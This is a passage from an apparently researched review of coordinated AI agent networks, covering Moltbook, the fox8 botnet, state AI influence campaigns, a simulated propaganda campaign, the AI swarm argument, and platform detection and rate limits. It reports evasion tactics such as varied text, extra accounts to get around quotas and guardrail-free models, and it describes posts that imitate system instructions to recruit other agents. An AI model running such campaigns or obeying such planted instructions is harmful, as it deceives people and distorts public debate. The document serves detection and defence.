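The last sign should not count as coordination, because any author who answers comments also posts in its own thread. It applied to 1,183 of the 3,734 flagged agents, though some also had other signs. Shared activity is ambiguous too. The closest pair, VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, were both active in 61 of the 64 windows in which either was active. A single operator could explain that, but so could the heartbeat, since two unrelated agents that post every 30 minutes have about a one-in-three chance of always landing in the same ten-minute windows.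 With thousands of agents, some pairs will match almost perfectly by chance.

Only 20 agents had three or more of the four signs, and for those a shared operator is much more likely. The true number of coordinated accounts could still be well above 20, because an operator who uses unrelated names and varied text, as the comment farm did, avoids two of the signs.

Ownership records do little to show whether agents or their operators were responsible. In *MoltGraph*, the only X handle with more than four agents belongs to Moltbook's founder, who had 2,328. *MoltGraph* attributes these agents to maintenance and testing, but doesn't report which of them posted or what they wrote.

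## Language model accounts that coordinate on human platforms

Operators also run networks of language model accounts on platforms built for people, where the accounts can boost one another and try to draw in human readers. Researchers have documented the boosting well but have much less evidence that people respond enough to keep such a loop going.

### The fox8 network

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early case on Twitter. ChatGPT sometimes refused an operator's request, and the operator's software posted the refusal as a tweet. Many of these refusals contained the phrase "as an AI language model", so Yang and Menczer searched for it in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. In a sample of 100, about three quarters were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the others kept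 linking to the same three websites, which imitated news outlets and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer then searched for those links and found 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8 after one of the sites.

The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and many used stolen selfies to look like real people. On average, 36% of an account's tweets were replies and 38% were reposts or quotes. The 1,205 refusals in their recent tweets give some idea of the operator's prompts. About 81% were responses to requests for harmful or negative content, although such requests are overrepresented because they are the most likely to trigger a refusal. Another 12% were responses to requests the model could not carry out, such as opening a tweet to reply to it.

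The average fox8 account followed about 13 others in the network. This number varied much less between accounts than it does among ordinary users, so the operator probably arranged the follows. The accounts also replied to each other, with a 0.2% chance that one account had replied to any other given account. The chance was 0.016% among 7,972 accounts outside the network that had posted the same phrase. This twelvefold gap exaggerates the difference in behaviour, because any two accounts are less likely to meet in a larger group. On average, each fox8 account had replied to about 2.3 others in its group, and each comparison account to about 1.3. The pattern of follows is therefore better evidence of coordination than the replies.

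The fox8 accounts may not have produced much feedback. Yang and Menczer suspect that fixed probabilities determined whether an account posted, replied or reposted, and that ChatGPT only supplied the words. If so, one account's tweet could change what another wrote but not how much it wrote. The network's reach was also small. The average account had 74 followers, about 14 of them other fox8 accounts.

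Detection tools performed badly. Botometer, which was trained to spot automated accounts before ChatGPT existed, recognised almost none of the fox8 accounts. GPTZero, which estimates whether a language model wrote a text, gave probabilities near zero even for the refusals. OpenAI's own classifier did better when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores across each account's tweets, separating the 1,140 fox8 accounts from 1,140 human ones with an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) But they had picked the threshold that gave the best score on those same accounts. On a random sample of 1,986 Twitter accounts, the classifier flagged 815, or 41%. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets,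 and even "thank you" scored above the threshold.

The operator's carelessness exposed the network. A simple keyword filter would have blocked the refusals, and an operator can now use an open model with its safeguards removed, which would rarely refuse.

### A counterpart in 2026

More recent networks use the model for more tasks. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel ran agents on open Chinese models. According to the US officials and security researchers it cites, hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages.

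The most detailed report concerns IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, because one of its founders, Maor Sellek, spoke on the record. According to *NYT*, a Jerusalem Post article about the same investigation, Sellek said that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave control of them to agents running on a DeepSeek model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, with little success. Sellek called this defensive research and denied that the company runs influence campaigns. The agents posted both for and against Israel's prime minister before an election, which is consistent with either a test or an attempt to inflame the debate.

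*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a fuller reprint of the investigation, includes a different version from a US official, who says the agents created thousands of accounts themselves. The difference matters because buying accounts costs an operator more as the network grows.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers, but the reprint doesn't report how many of them were real people or how they responded. It describes the campaigns as crude.

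Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) supports the general trend. Every covert influence network it covers used generative AI, if only for profile photos, and several were experimenting with automating both the writing and the distribution of posts. But neither Meta nor the news reports published measurements of who replied to whom, like those Yang and Menczer made for fox8, so it is unclear how much the newer agents respond to each other and how much they follow their operators' plans.

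### A simulated campaign

Researchers can see in a simulation what each agent knew before it acted. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 50 agents on an artificial version of X. Ten were campaign agents, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. All 50 ran on Llama 3.3 70B, which is now an old model. At each of 50 steps, an agent saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from other accounts chosen at random.

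The researchers ran each of three conditions three times. In the first, campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, their prompts also named their nine teammates. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five steps. The agents received figures on how their recent posts had done, each proposed three recommendations, and a separate agent merged these into five strategies for everyone.

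| Measure among campaign agents | Shared goal | Teammates named | Joint deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Density (share of possible links between teammates that existed) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reciprocity (how often links went both ways) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
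| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Reposts by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that naming teammates produced nearly as much coordination as deliberation did. That is true of the links between agents, but few more were possible. Ten agents can have only 90 one-way links, and at a density of 0.89, 80 of them already existed. Deliberation added more on measures that could still rise further, accounting for over half of the total increase in overlapping reposts and about 40% of the increase in reposts by ordinary users.

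The first column may be the more surprising one, because agents that knew only their goal picked a teammate 82% of the time when they reposted. Only nine of the 49 other agents were teammates, so an agent reposting at random would have picked one about 18% of the time. The secret hashtag probably explains much of the difference. At first only teammates used it, so an agent looking for posts to promote could find its allies without a list of names.

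A list of teammates' names makes coordination even easier, because a campaign agent choosing from 100 posts can simply boost those nine accounts. The agents don't need to exchange plans, because each can see in the feed what the others have posted. They also don't need to divide the work, since the same action is useful for all of them. Deliberation would presumably matter more in a task where agents had to do different things. Some agents also copied their teammates' choices. One said it was reposting something because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates". This would be a small popularity loop inside the campaign, although a model's stated reason isn't always what caused its choice.

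The paper describes the second condition inconsistently. The main text states that no condition included explicit guidelines for coordination, but the appendix describes the prompt that names teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, some of the increase may come from those instructions rather than from knowing who the teammates were. Giving agents the names without the instructions would separate the two effects.

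The researchers acted as the operator and assigned the goal, the hashtag and, in two conditions, the team. This was therefore not spontaneous collusion, in which agents with separate tasks would form a joint aim by themselves. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) that such agents can push shared narratives "without human control". That describes the individual posts fairly well, but not the campaign's purpose, which the researchers chose.

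The campaign's effect on its audience is harder to interpret. More than 80% of sympathetic users had adopted the hashtag by the time they had seen ten campaign posts containing it, while opposed users took much longer. But these users were agents running on the same model as the campaigners, and using a hashtag doesn't imply agreement. The discussions were also shallow. Their average depth, counting reposts and replies, was between 0.53 and 0.60, so at least 40% of campaign posts in every condition got no response. Comments from ordinary users stayed at about 0.33 per post however well the campaign agents coordinated.

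### The argument about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that networks like these could become much more dangerous. They define a swarm as a group of agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their wording, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

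Their central argument is that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is reasonable if those others formed their views independently. When one operator controls a thousand accounts, they carry no more information than one account, but readers can't tell. Some readers adopt the opinion and repeat it, so real people join the false majority. This is the same loop as in the song experiment, except that invented people take the place of the early choosers.

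Schroeder and colleagues describe two more loops. In the first, agents could test many versions of a message, measure which ones people respond to, and produce more of those. In the second, slower loop, posts by agents end up in the training data of later models, which then repeat the same claims. They cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network as an early sign of the second loop. The network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that automated programs will collect them.

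They say these harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. More basically, a swarm might not reach or persuade many people, since making text easier to produce doesn't create more attention. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human staff limited that operation's speed and scale. Agents would remove this limit, but they would not necessarily reach the other 99% of users.

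More recent evidence mostly supports the doubt. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that deceptive uses of generative AI in the 2024 elections were more limited than researchers had expected. According to Cyber Security News, a study of Russian and Chinese influence accounts on X by the firm Two Six Technologies found that a typical account got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. Even if every engagement were a reply, the reply ratio would be between 0.02 and 0.33, far too low for a discussion to sustain itself. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year got 17 to 22 engagements per post, but they had tens of thousands of real followers, and building an audience like that is much harder than creating a thousand new accounts.

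Engagement counts miss people who read a post without reacting to it. *Digital Yard Signs*, a report from Clemson University, describes a network of at least 686 accounts, according to DW, that posted only replies in real users' threads. The replies received few likes or reposts, but each reached some of the thread's readers. NBC News quotes a researcher, Linvill, as saying that the accounts in another such network are there "to just be occasionally seen in those replies". People who see a reply aren't necessarily persuaded by it. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory studies, but those participants read the text because researchers asked them to.

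It is also uncertain whether many accounts persuade better than one. Usman and Williamson found no reliable advantage when exposure was equal, but the readers in their study were agents. A platform could test this on people by hiding a suspected network's posts from a random half of users and comparing what the two halves later write.

### Groups of people and agents

Two experiments put people and agents in the same network, though neither included a campaign. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, arranged positions in a five-by-five grid. Each position began with a statement on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, with slightly more in favour than against. A participant saw the statements at neighbouring positions and the previous one at its own, picked the one the group would most likely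 agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views. A new participant then took over the position, and this continued for eight rounds in all. Nobody told the human participants which statements came from a model.

The human network used 200 people, and the mixed one used 100 people and 100 turns by Grok 4 Fast. The researchers scored each statement as 1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against) and measured polarization as the variance of the scores, which was close to 1 at the start:

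| Network | Runs | Final polarization | Final correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok only | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The mixed network ended up the least polarized, but this could easily be chance. The confidence interval for the Grok networks implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between single runs, which is larger than the gap between the mixed and human networks. Statements against the claim disappeared from the mixed network, leaving only supportive and neutral ones, so its low polarization doesn't mean that the two sides met in the middle.

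The instructions mattered about as much as the mix of participants. When Gaubert and colleagues asked Grok for its own opinion instead of the group's, final polarization in the Grok networks rose from 0.36 to 0.57. Each person took only one turn, so the experiment could track how statements changed but not whether anyone changed their mind.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of grid for 25 rounds of storytelling, with 879 people and GPT-4o. Every position began with a story about a man named John whose cat had his missing key. Participants picked a neighbour's story and elaborated on it, and other people rated the results for creativity from 1 to 5. Stories from the GPT-4o network averaged 3.57, compared with 2.48 for people and 2.33 for the mixed network.

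The researchers measured variety as 1 minus the average similarity in wording between stories. The GPT-4o network started with the most varied stories, but its variety fell by 0.034 as the stories drifted towards words like "cosmic" and "celestial", much as paired models do in long conversations. Variety in the mixed network rose by 0.098 and ended higher than in any other network. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while GPT-4o tended to discard them, so the mixed network kept receiving both kinds of story.

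This suggests that human participants can interrupt a drift that models would otherwise reinforce in each other. But the evidence is thin, because the participant numbers imply that each condition had only one network. They also imply that people took about 41% of the turns in the mixed network, not the half that Shiiku and colleagues describe.

In both experiments, the agents had the same task as the people and no agenda of their own, and there were no votes or ranking. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) recommends comparing human, AI and mixed groups while holding everything else fixed. For the simulated campaign, that would mean replacing the 40 ordinary users played by Llama with people, who might ignore the ten campaign agents far more often than Llama did.

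## How platforms detect and limit automated posting

Platforms built for people try to detect whether an account is automated. On Moltbook every account is supposed to be automated, so it is more useful to know who controls an account and whether it acts together with others. Moltbook's checks have mostly established only that somebody owns an X account, or that whoever is posting can use a language model. Posting limits can slow a feedback loop without identifying operators or coordinated accounts, but they usually apply to each account separately, so an operator can get around them by opening more accounts.

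### Signs that accounts share an operator

Extremely fast posting is good evidence of a script. A simple rate threshold would have caught Hackerclaw's 4,999 posts in one minute. But *When Agents Talk* describes a second campaign by the same two accounts that day, which began with 1,018 posts in a minute and later slowed to about 30 a minute. A threshold of 500 posts a minute would have missed most of the later bursts. Timing is a much weaker sign at ordinary speeds, as Li's attempt to detect human influence showed. Unrelated agents on the same heartbeat can also act at the same time.

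Checking for duplicate text catches only operators who don't bother to vary what their accounts post. Zerhoudi and colleagues listed the ten accounts that had written the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content. The first account's comments were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.934, but the eighth account's average was only 0.337.

Moltbook's spam flag seems to have missed a lot of obvious repetition too. It marked 131,657 posts in their data, but about 533,000 posts in the General submolt alone were token-minting commands. Unless the flag is absent from some records, it missed at least three quarters of those commands. It also marked 72,342 comments, far fewer than the 131,399 that Li attributes to the comment farm.

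Shared targets are better evidence of coordination when the target is obscure. Links to three unusual websites exposed the fox8 network on Twitter, and the comment farm's accounts kept commenting on the same posts, which few others had noticed. A popular target is much weaker evidence. Almost half of the 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted from Moltbook pointed to clawhub.ai, a site that distributes skills for OpenClaw agents. They attribute this to spam spread across many accounts, which may be right, but OpenClaw agents also have an ordinary reason to link there.

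Ownership records can miss a common operator entirely. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no bot farms in the X handles linked to agents, but their list of harmful accounts suggests otherwise. Five of the ten look almost the same:

| Measure | Range across the five accounts |
|---|---|
| Harmful posts and comments | 13,304–16,390 |
| Harmful share of everything they wrote | 63.5%–65.4% |
| Upvotes received | 11,210–13,350 |
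| Average similarity of an account's own comments | 0.496–0.530 |

A shared model and default persona could explain why the accounts' content was similar, but their closely matching volume and votes suggest that one operator ran all five with the same software. Together they wrote about 11% of all the harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues anonymised the accounts, so it is unclear whether they include the comment farm.

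An operator can also try to recruit agents that belong to other people. Posts in Hackerclaw's second campaign imitated hidden system instructions and contained fake commands to upvote and follow. An agent that obeyed would act as part of the campaign, but ownership records would correctly list an owner who had nothing to do with it. *When Agents Talk* did not measure how many agents obeyed.

Moltbook can't rely on other agents to flag harmful accounts. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had a downvote, and the ten most harmful accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

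### Claims, keys and early limits on Moltbook

When Moltbook launched, an agent that signed up sent its operator a claim link, and the operator posted on X to prove ownership, according to the steps that Willison reproduced. This ties each agent to an X account, but it doesn't show that each X account belongs to a different person or that a language model writes the posts. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone could publish as an "agent" with a plain web request, and that a simple loop could register millions of accounts because Moltbook didn't limit the rate of registration.

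The exposed database listed 1.5 million agents and roughly 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents per owner, and Wiz concluded that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots. But the average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli of Wiz had his own agent register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million included those, the remaining accounts averaged about 29 per owner.

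Many of the other registered agents may have had no owner, because an agent could register before anyone claimed it. This would help explain why Wiz's ratio differs from the nearly one-to-one match between agents and X handles that Zerhoudi and colleagues found, since they looked only at agents with a linked handle. De Marzo and colleagues found only 184,909 accounts that wrote anything in eight months. Wiz's ratio is therefore strong evidence that the registration count was inflated, but it does little to show that most owners ran dozens of active agents.

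On 6 June 2026, Moltbook listed 206,839 of its 2,895,874 registered agents (7.1%) as "human-verified", meaning that a person had vouched for the agent. The figure doesn't show how many different people vouched for agents, or whether the agents chose their own posts.

Moltbook's first posting limits were ineffective against the comment farm. On 31 January, Moltbook set a 20-second wait between comments and a cap of 100 comments a day. The wait alone would have limited each account to 4,320 comments a day, but each account in the farm published nearly 30,000 on 5 February. Either Moltbook didn't enforce the limits or the farm got around them. By the time Wilson and colleagues ran their agents, rate limits were stopping ordinary accounts, whose sessions kept starting but produced nothing visible.

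The security breach made even a genuine ownership claim unreliable. Until the early hours of 1 February (UTC), anyone who found the flaw could take an agent's login key and post as that agent, or edit existing posts. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people exploiting such flaws staged some of the most famous posts, including an appeal for a secret language that humans couldn't read. Moltbook then reset every key, which locked out anyone using a stolen one, but an owner with hundreds of accounts could still renew the keys for all of them.

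### Did the February rules work?

From 8 February, an agent could make at most three posts and 20 comments and create one submolt in its first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that new agents' average first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96, and they attribute the drop to the rule.

The details don't fit this explanation well. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts, which is impossible if all of them obeyed a limit of three. Other actions fell to about 0.4 per agent, far below the 20 comments the rule allowed. The token-minting flood came within four days of the rule. It peaked on 9 February in Feng and colleagues' data, while Zerhoudi and colleagues place the surge in posts on 11 and 12 February. The flood brought tens of thousands of new accounts that did little except post commands, which probably explains much of the drop. Repeating the comparison without the minting accounts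 would show how much the rule contributed.

On 14 February, Moltbook's instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion in the General submolt. Daily promotional posts about cryptocurrency fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167. But their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that other posts fell by about 79%. The ban may have had some effect, but most of the drop was part of a wider decline in posting there.

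The best-known measure is a garbled arithmetic puzzle meant to admit only AI. Its deadline is easy for a language model to meet but may be too short for a person typing by hand.

*When Agents Talk* says the puzzle was introduced in early February, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say it was introduced on 25 February. The later date is probably wrong, because 60.3% of posts in the week before 25 February already had the status "verified" and about 11% had failed. Zerhoudi and colleagues' test of the puzzle may therefore compare two weeks when it was already in use.

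They conclude that it failed, since daily posts rose by 160% after 25 February and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled. Splitting the posts by status gives a different picture:

| Posts per day | Week before 25 February | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| Verified | about 7,300 | about 8,700 |
| Pending | about 3,500 | about 21,100 |

Verified posts rose by only 19%. Wilson and colleagues report that posts with failed or expired puzzles remain invisible to the public, so the puzzle may have kept most of the surge out of the feed. However, the researchers' software could still retrieve pending posts, so some agents may have been able to read them too. Moltbook also relaxed its rules on following other agents at about the same time, which could have affected how much agents posted.

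### Using AI is not acting independently

Suppose an operator writes an advertisement and submits it from 500 accounts with a script that calls a language model only to solve the puzzles. All 500 accounts pass, even though one person chose every word. But an agent that picked its own subject can fail because it made an arithmetic mistake.

Solving the puzzle shows that the poster could use a language model for a few seconds, but not that the model wrote the post, that the agent decided to publish it, or that its operator has only one account. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* separates fully autonomous, human-directed and human-operated agents, and the same account can solve the puzzle in any of these roles.

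Meta's rules put more responsibility on owners. Soon after buying Moltbook in March, Meta invalidated all the keys again. Owners had to accept new terms and pass human verification to get new keys, according to a post quoted in *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026). The terms make owners solely responsible for what their agents do, and Digital Today reports that they also deny agents any legal rights. Liability gives owners a reason to supervise their agents, but the rules would limit fleets only if Meta could link the accounts to one person or capped the number of agents each person may verify.

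### Labels on human platforms and in law

Labels for automated accounts are more useful on platforms where most accounts belong to people. Twitter, now X, introduced a label in 2022 that names the account running the automated one. Reddit announced in March 2026 that it would label permitted automated accounts and ask suspicious accounts to prove that a person was behind them. Meta's long-standing policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the most relevant to Moltbook, because it targets networks of accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them.

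Some platform rules directly limit reply loops by restricting when bots can reply. X's automation rules restrict automatic replies to people who have asked for them, and Bluesky tells developers that a bot should interact only with users who tag it. A bot that follows such a rule doesn't reply to untagged posts, but two bots that tag each other could still keep replying indefinitely.

The totals platforms publish for removed fake accounts are little help in judging these rules. They combine accounts of every kind, and they can rise either because detection improved or because operators opened more accounts.

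Two duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to generate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. California's narrower law, in force since July 2019, bans using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

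None of these duties requires an operator to disclose how many accounts it runs. An operator could honestly label a thousand accounts as AI, and readers would still not know that the same operator controlled them all.

### How email stopped automatic replies

Automatic email replies can create a simpler version of the reply loop. If two people set up holiday replies, one person's reply can trigger the other's, which triggers the first again. RFC 3834, a technical standard Keith Moore wrote in 2004, describes how software can avoid this.

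An automatic reply should include the header line `Auto-Submitted: auto-replied`, and other responders should not answer a message that has this header. A responder must never reply to a message with an empty return address, so a sender can prevent automatic replies by leaving that address empty. A holiday notice should go to the same sender at most once in a period of several days, and the recommended default is seven days.

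The label works only if both programs follow the standard, but the per-sender limit works if either one does, because that program stops writing even if the other continues.

Copying the whole standard would silence Moltbook, where every message is automatic. Its limit per sender is easier to adapt. For example, an agent could reply to another agent at most three times a day in one thread. The two Discord agents in *Agents of Chaos* that replied to each other for at least nine days would have hit that limit on the first day if they sent more than three messages each. Nobody has tested such a rule on a public feed of agents.

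### Which limits slow which loop

| Measure | Loop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily quota and cooldown | replies | In use on Moltbook; no visible effect at first |
| Instruction not to post merely because time has passed | replies | In use on Moltbook; daily posts fell by 48%, with four days of data |
| Depth limit, or limit per sender | replies | Proposals only, for feeds of agents |
| Hidden counts | votes | Tested in the song experiment and simulated feeds |
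| Different order for each reader | votes | Tested in the song experiment |
| Filter for a copied format | imitation | Moltbook's ban had an uncertain effect |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance doesn't. The table doesn't support this very well. The 48% fall followed a sentence in the checklist, while the cap on comments, which was supposed to be a hard constraint, had no visible effect. How strict a rule sounds seems to matter less than whether software enforces it or agents read it on every visit.

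A quota also has to be low enough to affect the discussion. Suppose 50 agents each read all 40 new posts in a day and have a 3% chance of replying to each. Without a quota, the reply ratio is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5. With a quota of one reply a day, an agent replies if at least one of the 40 posts prompts it to:

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70

The 50 agents then write about 35 replies to 40 posts, and the ratio falls to 0.88. If replies count as new posts, each quota also sets a level at which the discussion stops growing:

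| Replies allowed per agent per day | Reply ratio at 40 posts a day | Growth stops at about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 30 posts a day |
| 2 | 1.30 | 80 posts a day |
| 100 | 1.5 | 5,000 posts a day |
| No quota | 1.5 | no limit |

Moltbook's cap of 100 would therefore not affect this discussion until it was already very large. A quota of one would stop it early but also prevent most useful conversations. A quota for each thread is a possible compromise, since an agent could join many discussions without dominating any.

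Owners can also evade per-account quotas by registering more accounts. At 100 comments per account, the farm of 5 February would have needed about 1,200 accounts to publish as much as its four accounts did. Registering that many would have been fairly easy on a platform where one researcher could register a million. A quota shared by all of an owner's agents would be much harder to evade, but it requires reliable ownership records, which Moltbook has lacked.

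Limits on reply depth would achieve less on Moltbook than they might in a two-way conversation. In Eziz's data, banning all replies to comments would have removed only about 13% of comments, because the rest answered the post directly. A cooldown mainly delays replies, but it also reduces their number if the post has dropped out of the feed by the time the agent is allowed to write again.

To limit the popularity loop, a platform can hide counts, which agents in the song experiment followed even when the order was random. It would have to remove the counts from the data it sends to agents as well as from the web page. It would also have to stop sorting by votes, because the order would still reveal which posts were popular. Showing each agent a different order should help most where agents favour whatever is at the top, because they would no longer all favour the same posts.

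A less drastic option is to hide only the first votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment on a human platform in which a single randomly assigned upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Early votes are also the easiest for an operator to fake. But no one has published a test of delayed vote counts on a live feed of agents.

Filters work best against posts that must follow a fixed format. The outside program only recognises mbc-20 commands that follow a set pattern, so a filter can look for the same pattern, whatever the token or amount. A filter for identical text would miss the same command with a different amount, and it would have little effect on the comment farm, which varied its text.
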